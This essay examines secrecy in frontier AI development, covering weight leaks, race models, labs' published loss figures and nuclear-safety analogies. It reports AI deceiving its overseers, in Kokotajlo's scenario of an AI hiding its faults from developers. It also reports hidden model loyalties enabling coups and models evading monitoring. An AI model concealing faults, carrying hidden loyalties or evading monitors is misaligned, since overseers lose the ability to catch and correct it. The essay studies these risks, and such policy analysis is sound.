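This particularly harms AI research, which often advances by combining ideas from different areas. The experts who favoured strict measures and those who stressed the drawbacks mostly agreed that the measures would improve security and that the drawbacks would be significant. They disagreed about whether protecting a given lab's secrets justified those drawbacks.

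Aschenbrenner is more optimistic, because some companies already keep secrets of this kind. Several people at quantitative trading firms told him that they could reveal enough in an hour's conversation to destroy their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their edge. This shows that a private company can protect a secret even when it is quick to explain. But trading firms have an easier task, because they do not sell the public a product that shows competitors what is possible and lets them collect its outputs.

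### What has leaked

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum and obtained information about how its researchers design models. The public learned of the breach only in 2024. AI Frontiers notes that the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, which suggests that someone with far fewer resources than a state could steal a lab's ideas.

US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI secrets in 2022 and 2023. According to the indictment, Ding copied them out using ordinary software on a company laptop, in a way that helped him avoid immediate detection. As an insider with legitimate access, he needed no advanced hacking. Situational Awareness argues that Google probably has the best security of any AI lab, and that the company caught him only because of other conduct, such as starting companies in China.

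Weights have leaked as well. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, referring to models from Meta and the French company Mistral. In other cases outsiders gained access to a model or to data without taking the weights. In 2025 researchers found a way into DeepSeek's databases, and a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. A company that shares a model with a few trusted partners also depends on their security.

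None of these is a confirmed theft of a leading lab's weights by a foreign state. That is somewhat reassuring, but a competent intelligence service would try to leave no trace. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed in 2024 that China was already downloading all the American labs' research every night. He offered no evidence, and outsiders have no good way to test the claim.

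Anthropic accuses three Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This needs no break-in, so guarding data centres and vetting staff don't prevent it. A lab can check who its customers are, look for suspicious patterns of use and hide the raw chain of thought, but a rival can still learn from any answer good enough to sell. The rival doesn't get the weights or the method behind them, and still has to train its own model. It is uncertain how much of a rival's progress comes from distillation, because rivals also develop their own ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success with little computing power at least partly to innovations in its algorithms.

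### How long a lead secrecy preserves

How far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models is a rough limit on the lead that secrecy gives closed models. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated from more general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on sale.

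A short delay can still leave a large difference in ability. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July the British and American governments' testing institutes examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Given 41 recent flaws in a web browser's engine, K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of them, while the strongest closed models did on about 20. In a simulated company network, K3 completed a 32-step intrusion once in ten attempts, and the best closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do, not what they would do for an ordinary customer. Woodward and Rogoyski call the remaining gap "real but narrowing".

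These lags suggest that Aschenbrenner's estimate of what secrets are worth was too high, at least so far. If better methods halve the computation needed every eight months, a tenfold advantage takes about 27 months of unshared progress. Seven months gives less than a twofold advantage. The labs' unreleased models are further ahead. Adding nine months for them, the top of Kokotajlo's 2025 guess, makes the advantage fourfold. Secrecy accounts for only part of that, because Chinese labs also have fewer advanced chips. But progress is uneven, and one unusually important method could be worth much more than the average.

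Aschenbrenner could reply that the lead is short because the labs have been careless, and proper security would lengthen it. He may be right about stolen methods, but stricter security would not stop rivals from distilling public models or making the same discoveries independently. Nobody knows how much of their progress depends on theft. A total lead of six to sixteen months, counting unreleased models, is well above the one or two months he feared, but only the upper part of that range reaches the one or two years he thought would leave time for safety.

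### Which secrets a secure system needs

*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces computer security's main lesson about secrecy to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military codes in 1883. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. In a modern cipher, for example, the method is public and only the key is secret. The opposite approach, "security by obscurity", depends on nobody finding out how the system works.

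Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a good design can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy. A company that does so may feel safer than it is, and it loses the help of outsiders who would have found its mistakes. Their example is anonymised data. Companies once published records with the names removed, believing this protected people's privacy, until researchers identified individuals in data from AOL and Netflix. Organisations then became more careful, and computer scientists developed ways to calculate some of the risks.

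Kerckhoffs's principle concerns the design of a security system, not the things the system protects, so it does not imply that labs should publish their weights or training methods. Passwords, encryption keys and weights all have to stay secret however good the rest of the system is. The theft of weights is harder to remedy than the theft of a key, because a lab can replace a stolen key within minutes but can never recall a stolen model. Whether outsiders would gain from seeing the training methods is a separate question, discussed in proposals to publish algorithms.

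The principle does apply to a lab's safeguards. If a filter against dangerous requests would fail once people learned how it worked, secrecy is hiding a flaw, and someone will probably find it by trial and error. Security researchers usually handle flaws like this by telling the company first and the public later, after the company has had time to fix them. Hall and colleagues note that many AI companies' terms of use forbid or discourage the research needed to find such flaws.

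It is still reasonable for labs to keep some details of their defences secret. RAND's SL3 includes decoys that look valuable and reveal an intruder who touches them, which works only if the intruder can't tell them from the real thing. Under SL4, labs should treat some details of how they secure model weights as sensitive, but as one precaution among several independent layers.

Full disclosure is also harder for AI than for ordinary software. Hall and colleagues point out that engineers can normally publish a program's design without the private data it handles, whereas a model's behaviour comes largely from its training data. If a lab publishes exactly how it scores a model, people can learn to satisfy the score without achieving what it was meant to measure, but outsiders who don't know the measure cannot fully understand the system. Hall and colleagues find no good parallel for this trade-off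 in computer security.

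## Does secrecy slow the race between developers or speed it up?

A lead over rivals makes AI safer only if the leading lab uses some of that time for caution. Whether it does depends partly on what it knows about the others, since a lab that thinks a competitor is close behind has a reason to skip a test or shorten a delay. Secrecy slows rivals by keeping useful methods from them. It also hides each lab's progress, and the effect of that on a race is much less clear.

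### Openness and the size of the lead

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Bostrom (2017) considered several kinds of openness, including about source code, scientific results, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, since it lets more people use and build on the work.

Bostrom worried about the period when someone is close to building very advanced AI. If developers share code and science then, the followers catch up, and the leader may no longer be able to win while using any safety method that takes time or limits performance. He thought openness about capabilities might have the same effect. He saw no such problem with openness about safety measures and goals, which he considered plausibly good for present and future generations.

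### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modeled this worry mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

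A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, and winning would then be worth roughly *s* − *d* to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore better than staying behind only if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader can keep its safety as high as *d*/*e* without being overtaken, or be completely safe if *d* is at least as large as *e*.

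With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. The second team could overtake the leader only by dropping all its precautions, which would guarantee a disaster and gain it nothing. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

The same rule quantifies Bostrom's concern about sharing code and science. If a published method lets the second team narrow the gap from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 90% at an enmity of 1, and from 40% to 80% at an enmity of 0.5.

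Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens if teams know less. In one version each team knows only its own capability, and in another no team knows even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters a lot, high enmity (μ = 2, *e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
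| Capability matters little, lower enmity (μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever a rival is close, even if both teams are very good. When each team knows only its own capability, a very good team expects to win anyway and stays careful. Only weak teams take big safety risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't react to its position, so it chooses one moderate level of safety.

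Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that more knowledge means more danger, but in their analysis they acknowledge an exception, shown in the second row of the table. Total ignorance is the safest case in their model, and they defended it as realistic in 2013 because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. It is hardly possible now, because labs constantly measure their own models. In practice, labs can only choose between private and public knowledge, and neither is always safer in the model.

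These results depend on several assumptions. The team with the best score is certain to win, however small its lead. Information reveals where a team stands but doesn't help anyone move faster. The teams cannot make agreements, and there are no regulators, customers or voters who might react to what a team discloses. Leaving these groups out matters a great deal here, because much of the case for transparency depends on their reactions.

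### When knowing the gap calms a race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the best performer always wins. In their model two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and each state's chance of winning depends on its performance *k*, which is again capability minus safety:

P(state 1 wins) = exp(*m k*₁) / (exp(*m k*₁) + exp(*m k*₂))

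The number *m* measures how strongly performance determines the winner. A state that leads by 0.3 in performance wins about 57% of the time when *m* is 1 and about 95% when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100%, as in the earlier model, where the better performer always wins.

Making capabilities public has two opposite effects. If states learn that they are far apart, they compete less, because the one behind has little to gain from cutting corners and the leader has little to fear. If they learn that they are close, they cut safety sharply to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge in most races.

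In the race to build the atomic bomb, American uncertainty about German progress was one reason for putting speed before safety. *Newsweek* quoted Albert Einstein in 1947 as saying that he would not have supported the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. But secrecy also slowed the German project, because Fermi withheld his graphite measurement. These effects are compatible because the first came from secrecy about progress and the second from secrecy about a method.

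It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is (*m*), and nobody has measured it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, which describes many frontier models. It would be higher still if AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into a permanent one. But research also involves luck, which lowers *m*. Labs that believe the first to automate its research will win everything may behave as if *m* were high even if it is not.

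A bigger lead isn't always safer, either. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a trailing state will usually wait to use a risky technology until it catches up, if hostility is moderate or the state is not very capable. So a lab or country that uses secrecy to lengthen its lead over a bitter enemy can't count on the enemy staying cautious.

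Information also calms people only if they believe it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, which is close to the role of *d* in the model. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind, yet many Americans kept describing China as catching up or about to win. Qian thinks the cause is anxiety more than a lack of data. If so, publishing more capability scores will slow the race less than the model implies.

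### Are rivals already racing as hard as they can?

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who guessed how far internal models were ahead of public ones, used to agree that openness was dangerous. He expected it to produce an intense race, won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AI aggressively to seize power. In 2025 he explained in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* why he had changed his mind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.)

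He had come to think that rivals would race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless" of what a lab announced. He also expected the Chinese government to find out anyway, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union. On this view, secrecy does little to slow competitors and mostly keeps the news from people who might have slowed the race. He argues separately that secrecy leaves too few people to check the work.

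Kokotajlo wanted the public to know what the latest systems can do and scientists to be able to study them, while the weights stayed protected. He thought publishing a lab's arguments that its models are safe would do little to speed up a foreign rival.

His argument is weaker for competitors at home. One American lab probably can't spy on another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project, so it may not know which line of research is paying off until the other lab announces a result. It may then use the news to persuade investors to fund the same research.

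Anthropic has cited the risk of speeding up other developers as a reason for secrecy. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating, and Anthropic redacted much of it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

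Followers seem to gain a lot from leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. The Chinese labs distil American models, copy proven efficiency gains, and pick up ideas from blog posts, spies and parties.

The estimate is compatible with Kokotajlo's argument, which was about effort, because a lab working as hard as possible can still go faster when somebody shows it a better method. But the estimate also suggests that revealing methods affects the race more than announcing milestones, and that a lab reveals a lot simply by selling its models. ChinaTalk argues that if American labs held each new model back for another six months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might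 hardly change.

Kokotajlo's defenders could point out that gossip and departing staff may already give competitors much of the information an announcement would contain. If only the careful labs publish, the careless ones learn from them and share nothing in return, which is a reason to ask every lab for the same disclosures.

Events in 2026 count against the claim that labs always race as hard as they can. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September, after one of them reached the internet when it should not have. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), a sceptical column about the companies' calls for a slowdown, notes that OpenAI admitted its pause made it less competitive. These delays are short, but they show that labs have some room to slow down and that they worry about what competitors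 will do in the meantime. Information about rivals is therefore more important than Kokotajlo assumed, and it could lead a lab to either speed up or slow down.

### Does better security make the prize worth racing for?

Some people argue that lock-down speeds up the race. Developers would gain little by paying to train a model that anyone could steal, but if nobody could steal it, the first developer might keep an enormous advantage, which would give everyone a strong reason to get there first. Each improvement in security would then make racing a little more attractive.

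Weak security has not kept investment low, as it should have if this effect were large. The labs' defences would probably not stop a well-resourced state, yet Infobae puts four of OpenAI's contracts for computing power at about $710 billion, to be paid over several years. That is 14 times what the company earns in a year at its current rate.

The likely explanation is that a foreign intelligence service that steals a model takes few of the lab's customers. A company that openly sold a stolen model would face lawsuits, and the original developer could earn money from the model for months before a better one replaced it. Protection against spies therefore adds little to a company's reasons to invest. It could matter much more to a government deciding whether to fund a national project, because a government cares whether its enemy gets a copy.

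The race model helps show what is uncertain here, although Armstrong and colleagues did not apply it to theft. Better security protects the leader's advantage, which raises *d*. It also stops the losers from getting a copy of the winner's AI, so they mind losing more, which raises *e*. If *d* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6. If security raises *d* to 0.4 and *e* to 0.6, safety improves to about 0.67. But if *d* rises to 0.4 and *e* to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5.

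The incentive is real, but the argument gives no reason to think it outweighs the benefit of a longer lead. It also leaves out misuse by whoever steals the model. It is a better argument for combining security with some promise to share the benefits, which would limit hostility, than for leaving the weights easy to steal.

### Publishing progress so that labs can agree on limits

Armstrong and colleagues noted that teams could agree to stop racing, but that secrecy makes such an agreement harder to reach because teams trust each other less. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published sensitive figures about their progress, partly to make common limits possible.

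OpenAI went first, on 22 November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It includes figures showing how well OpenAI's models predict text after pre-training alone. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes this type of data as a closely guarded trade secret at most labs.

The measure is called log-perplexity, or pre-training loss. A model reads a text it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%.

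GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%, OpenAI's models began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that labs agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

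He acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. They may also hint at its methods. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 on. A competitor that had given up on better pre-training would learn that this work was producing gains again. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation.

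Pachocki does not reveal the methods behind the improvement or the computing power each model used. The test text is OpenAI's own internal code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first threshold or date for the proposed limits, and that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider different labs' scores directly comparable.

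Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The curve goes back to the first Claude model of 2023 and, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model is clearly more capable than the best Claude model on sale, a gap that outsiders previously had to guess at.

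Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought loss alone would make a poor limit, because it misses what models learn from reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures, which compare loss with a score for general capability that Anthropic uses internally:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
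|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was the more capable model.

Kaplan also argues that a lab could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. He adds that a limit on pre-training alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models unintended aims. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

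On the same day, McCandlish revealed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some with far fewer. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that McCandlish thought the public interest in this figure outweighed the competitive harm of publishing it. Outsiders who judged Anthropic's progress by how much computing power they supposed it used had been misled, and a regulator whose rules covered only larger training runs might be misled too. But McCandlish gave only a ceiling for most of the models rather than individual figures, and the month before, Anthropic had withheld from METR's readers what was driving its speedup.

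Both companies disclosed roughly how far they had got but kept most of their methods secret. The race models deal with this kind of information, and they would predict more danger if the figures showed two labs nearly level in a decisive race. The labs are counting on being able to agree on a limit before that happens. *The IAEA Solution* describes another possible bargain, in which the leader shares some discoveries if the follower gives up a dangerous line of work. Rival states would also want a way to check on each other.

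Such an agreement may not be legal. In September, six days after the heads of the leading companies publicly supported a slower pace, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had agreed to hold back improvements to their products. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful and has promised to publish its perplexity results regularly. A lab can still publish its figures and adopt a limit by itself, but it would bear the commercial cost alone.

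## What goes wrong when only a few people know what has been built?

The race models assume that a lab knows how safe its own AI is. Real labs have to find out, and a secret project has fewer people who might notice a mistake. This lack of scrutiny is one of Daniel Kokotajlo's two main objections to building very advanced AI in secret. The other is that secrecy could give a few people enormous power.

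### Kokotajlo's argument

In his 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project on why he changed his mind about openness, Kokotajlo predicts that the first company to build AGI will keep it secret for some months. Only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff will know what the newest systems can do. The leaders will fear public anger, faster competitors and a government shutdown. Secrecy will also be easier than it was for past companies, because AI will do much of the research and fewer people will need to know.

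A few dozen people will then have to work out whether the AI can be trusted. Some faults stay visible, but others lead the AI to hide them from its developers. Kokotajlo expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few of the second kind. Once the AI is more capable than the people checking it and has wide access to the company's systems, a single fault of this kind could be catastrophic.

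The people who decide how to respond to a warning will also have a stake in the decision. Suppose researchers propose retraining a system so that people can follow its reasoning. This would take a lot of time and money and make the system less powerful, and it might not work. The executives and White House officials making the choice would have approved the earlier methods, and would want to believe that they had not been taking huge risks. They could ask outside experts, but each one might leak the secret.

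Kokotajlo thinks even an ill-intentioned company would tell the White House about its project, as protection against whistleblowers. A president who first heard of the project from a worried employee might shut it down, whereas one who was already keeping the secret would be more likely to see that employee as a traitor.

Even if the AI were safe, the small group in charge of it would have unprecedented power. They might mean to share that power, but they might also fear prosecution for reckless decisions they made while building the AI, and ask it how to avoid a trial. Kokotajlo once thought the best protection was for good people to build AGI first, but he now thinks they would be tempted too.

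Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examine how AI could help someone seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. AI that does their work would remove this check. A head of state or a company's leaders could make such AI loyal to themselves. Someone could build in a hidden loyalty that passes from one generation of models to the next, or a small group could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking. Secrecy makes hidden loyalties and exclusive access much easier, since outsiders can't inspect a model they don't know exists.

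Kokotajlo is broadly right that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it better from Congress than from the Soviet Union. He adds that they feared Congress would cut off their funding. The War Department told a few congressional leaders about the project in 1944, but most members voted for the money without knowing its purpose. The Soviet Union had sources inside the Los Alamos laboratory. Germany learned little, however, so the example doesn't show that secrecy fails against every foreign enemy.

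Kokotajlo wants companies to promise, and governments to require, disclosures that begin once a company's models reach certain test scores. The company would then publish its best internal results and let at least 10,000 outside researchers use its internal models under heavy monitoring. It would also publish a safety case and let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the company's reasoning. He accepts that the same few people would still make the decisions and that some bad actors would learn things sooner. He doesn't discuss distillation, although 10,000 accounts with access to an unreleased model would give rivals many opportunities for it.

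Labs have since been more open about their progress than he predicted, but outsiders cannot tell from Anthropic's loss curve whether its unreleased models are safe.

### Errors that powerful people want to keep

Kokotajlo's argument about decision-makers who have a stake in the outcome has a Cold War predecessor, *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989). Its title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr's remark that secrecy is a dictatorship's best weapon and openness should be a democracy's. Kantrowitz defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepted that openness also helps adversaries, but thought a democracy gains more from it than they do.

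His main reason is that secret projects are bad at correcting "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for the sake of their prestige, politics or money. Correcting an "ordinary" error doesn't embarrass anyone powerful. In open science, critics attack cherished errors in journals and at meetings, but in a secret project the dispute becomes an internal political battle, and the side with more power usually wins, however technical the arguments sound. A safety method that a lab's chief executive has praised to investors could easily become a cherished error.

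Kantrowitz expected secrecy to do the most damage in projects that attempt a big advance, because these depend on new ideas and on finding mistakes, whereas a small improvement depends mostly on planning. He also expected the damage to grow over time, as people learn that secrecy can hide waste and help a career, and the habit spreads. An organisation set up in an emergency may work well in secret at first because its staff still have the habits of open science. This would explain the success of the Manhattan Project, but it also makes the theory hard to disprove, because a defender can say that any secret project that succeeded was still at an early stage.

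Kantrowitz proposed running small public research programmes alongside the secret ones, without access to the secret programmes' results. A former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) had objected to open research on codes, partly because it might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that if a handful of academics could find what those countries' secret services had missed, they might also find what the NSA had missed.

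Critics reply that Kantrowitz gives few examples and almost no data. Many companies develop products in secret without failing, although their customers eventually find out whether the products work. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important method of breaking ciphers, years before academics did. Some secret agencies have existed for decades with no obvious sign of steady decline. Kantrowitz also admitted that researchers like himself are biased towards openness, because publishing earns them rewards. But some people who did secret work agreed with him. For example, the hydrogen bomb physicist Edward Teller cited the same remark by Bohr when he argued for more openness in *Secrecy in Science* (1987).

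During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, about one in every 25 it received. It lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945, which let Gross (2022) study the effects of the secrecy in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. Firms that received many orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had been secret for a long time, apparently because nobody had built on them. But the orders also kept information from spreading, as new technical terms from the secret patents seldom appeared in print until the war was over.

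This supports Kantrowitz's view that secrecy slows later invention, though Gross did not study corruption or uncorrected errors. The rules also made secrecy easier to start than to stop. Any one of four agencies could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree to release it. Officials individually lifted only 311 of 4,837 recorded orders. A company has the same imbalance if any one of several departments can block a publication.

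### Three nuclear cases

Nuclear energy has better-documented examples of dangers that some people understood and others needed to know about.

A wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the explosive form of uranium for the bomb that Los Alamos was designing. The Army wanted to keep knowledge of the bomb at Los Alamos, so senior staff at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and ordinary workers did not know what they were making. Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting because the plant kept getting its measurements wrong. Segrè saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They saw no reason not to, and were alarmed when he asked whether it would explode.

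The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, which makes them far more effective at splitting uranium. By Feynman's account, a chain reaction in water needs less than a hundredth as much material. Such a reaction could kill the people nearby, though it would not explode like a bomb.

Los Alamos sent Feynman to inspect the plant, and he found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not those on the other side of the wall. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them, and the colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

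Feynman was a famous storyteller recalling events from decades earlier, so he may have embellished the details. If his account is roughly right, secrecy left the workers ignorant and also kept the Army's mistaken calculation away from the people who could correct it. To fix the problem, the staff needed to know how neutrons behave in water and how far apart to keep the boxes. They did not need to know how to build a bomb, and nothing had to be published.

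The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 involved a flaw that Soviet engineers had already measured. Operators stop a reactor by lowering rods that absorb neutrons. In Chernobyl's RBMK reactors, most rods had a length of graphite attached below them, with 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite when the rod was fully raised. Lowering the rod replaced this water with graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction in the lower part of the reactor could speed up before the absorbing section arrived. An emergency shutdown could therefore briefly increase the power. According to *Reasons and scale of the accident*, published by the Chernobyl plant, tests in December 1983 had demonstrated the effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded.

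The operators also misunderstood one of their most important limits, the minimum amount of control rod they had to keep in the reactor. They thought it was only for spreading the power evenly. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, concluded in its 1992 report INSAG-7 that they did not know that going below the minimum made the reactor more unstable. The equipment that measured the amount of rod in the reactor was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The design documents also described one of the reactor's main responses to steam as stabilising, when in practice it could be destabilising.

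Outsiders received wrong information even after the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's first report, in 1986, said that safety procedures had forbidden running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts of heat. No such rule existed. The report had relied on what Soviet experts said in conversation. As a result, foreign engineers had an account for several years that placed too much blame on the operators.

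Secrecy was only part of the cause at Chernobyl. The operators did go below the minimum for the control rods. Engineers had tested the flaw on that same reactor, so some people at the plant must have known about it, and the industry carried out its planned improvements slowly or not at all. If other engineers and foreign regulators had known about the flaw, they might have pushed for faster action, but that would not have guaranteed a fix.

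Nobody had classified anything at Davis-Besse, a new nuclear plant in Ohio. On 24 September 1977 its reactor lost part of its cooling system, pressure rose, and a relief valve stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Derivan, the shift supervisor, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event started almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island 18 months later. Devanney adds in *A Little Background* that the two plants had nearly identical Babcock & Wilcox reactors. Davis-Besse was still raising its power for the first time, and its reactor was undamaged.

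Joseph Kelly and Bert Dunn, engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, worried that operators in this situation would turn off the emergency cooling water too soon. Kelly wrote a memo about it on 1 November 1977, and Dunn later confirmed in a deposition to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, that the two had already been discussing the concern. The company did not get the warning to the operators at Three Mile Island. On 28 March 1979 they cut back the emergency water while a stuck valve drained the reactor, and about half of its core melted. Newspapers soon reported that Babcock & Wilcox's analyses might have prevented the accident or greatly reduced it if the company had passed them on in time. The NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* takes up this question.

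Davis-Besse shows that warnings can be lost for reasons other than secrecy. Abolishing every confidentiality rule would not have helped, because nobody was responsible for turning an engineer's memo into an instruction for every plant with the same reactor design. AI labs could fail in the same way even if they published a great deal, since a finding on page 90 of a system card may never reach the people who need it.

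### Confidential sharing between operators

American nuclear companies responded to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. INPO collects reports of events at its members' plants, works out which ones matter elsewhere and sends the lessons to all members. It also inspects plants, using teams that include staff from other companies, and grades them. The plant's managers and the heads of other companies learn the results, but the public does not.

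INPO addresses what went wrong at Davis-Besse because it has the job of spreading lessons among plants. Its members have a strong reason to cooperate, since an accident at one plant could lead the public to reject every plant. A poor grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of other chief executives and can raise the plant's insurance costs. The NRC can also punish companies that do badly, so INPO does not depend on goodwill alone.

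INPO has defended its confidentiality by arguing that staff speak more frankly when the public won't read what they say. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued for reports that INPO had given the NRC on condition that they stay private. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them, partly out of concern that companies would stop volunteering such information. The public therefore has to judge INPO mostly by the industry's later safety record, which stricter regulation and better equipment also affected.

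AI companies have a weaker version of this in the Frontier Model Forum. *On closed-door AI safety research* says that in March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. As far as outsiders can tell, the agreement does not cover methods for making models safer, and it is unclear how binding it is.

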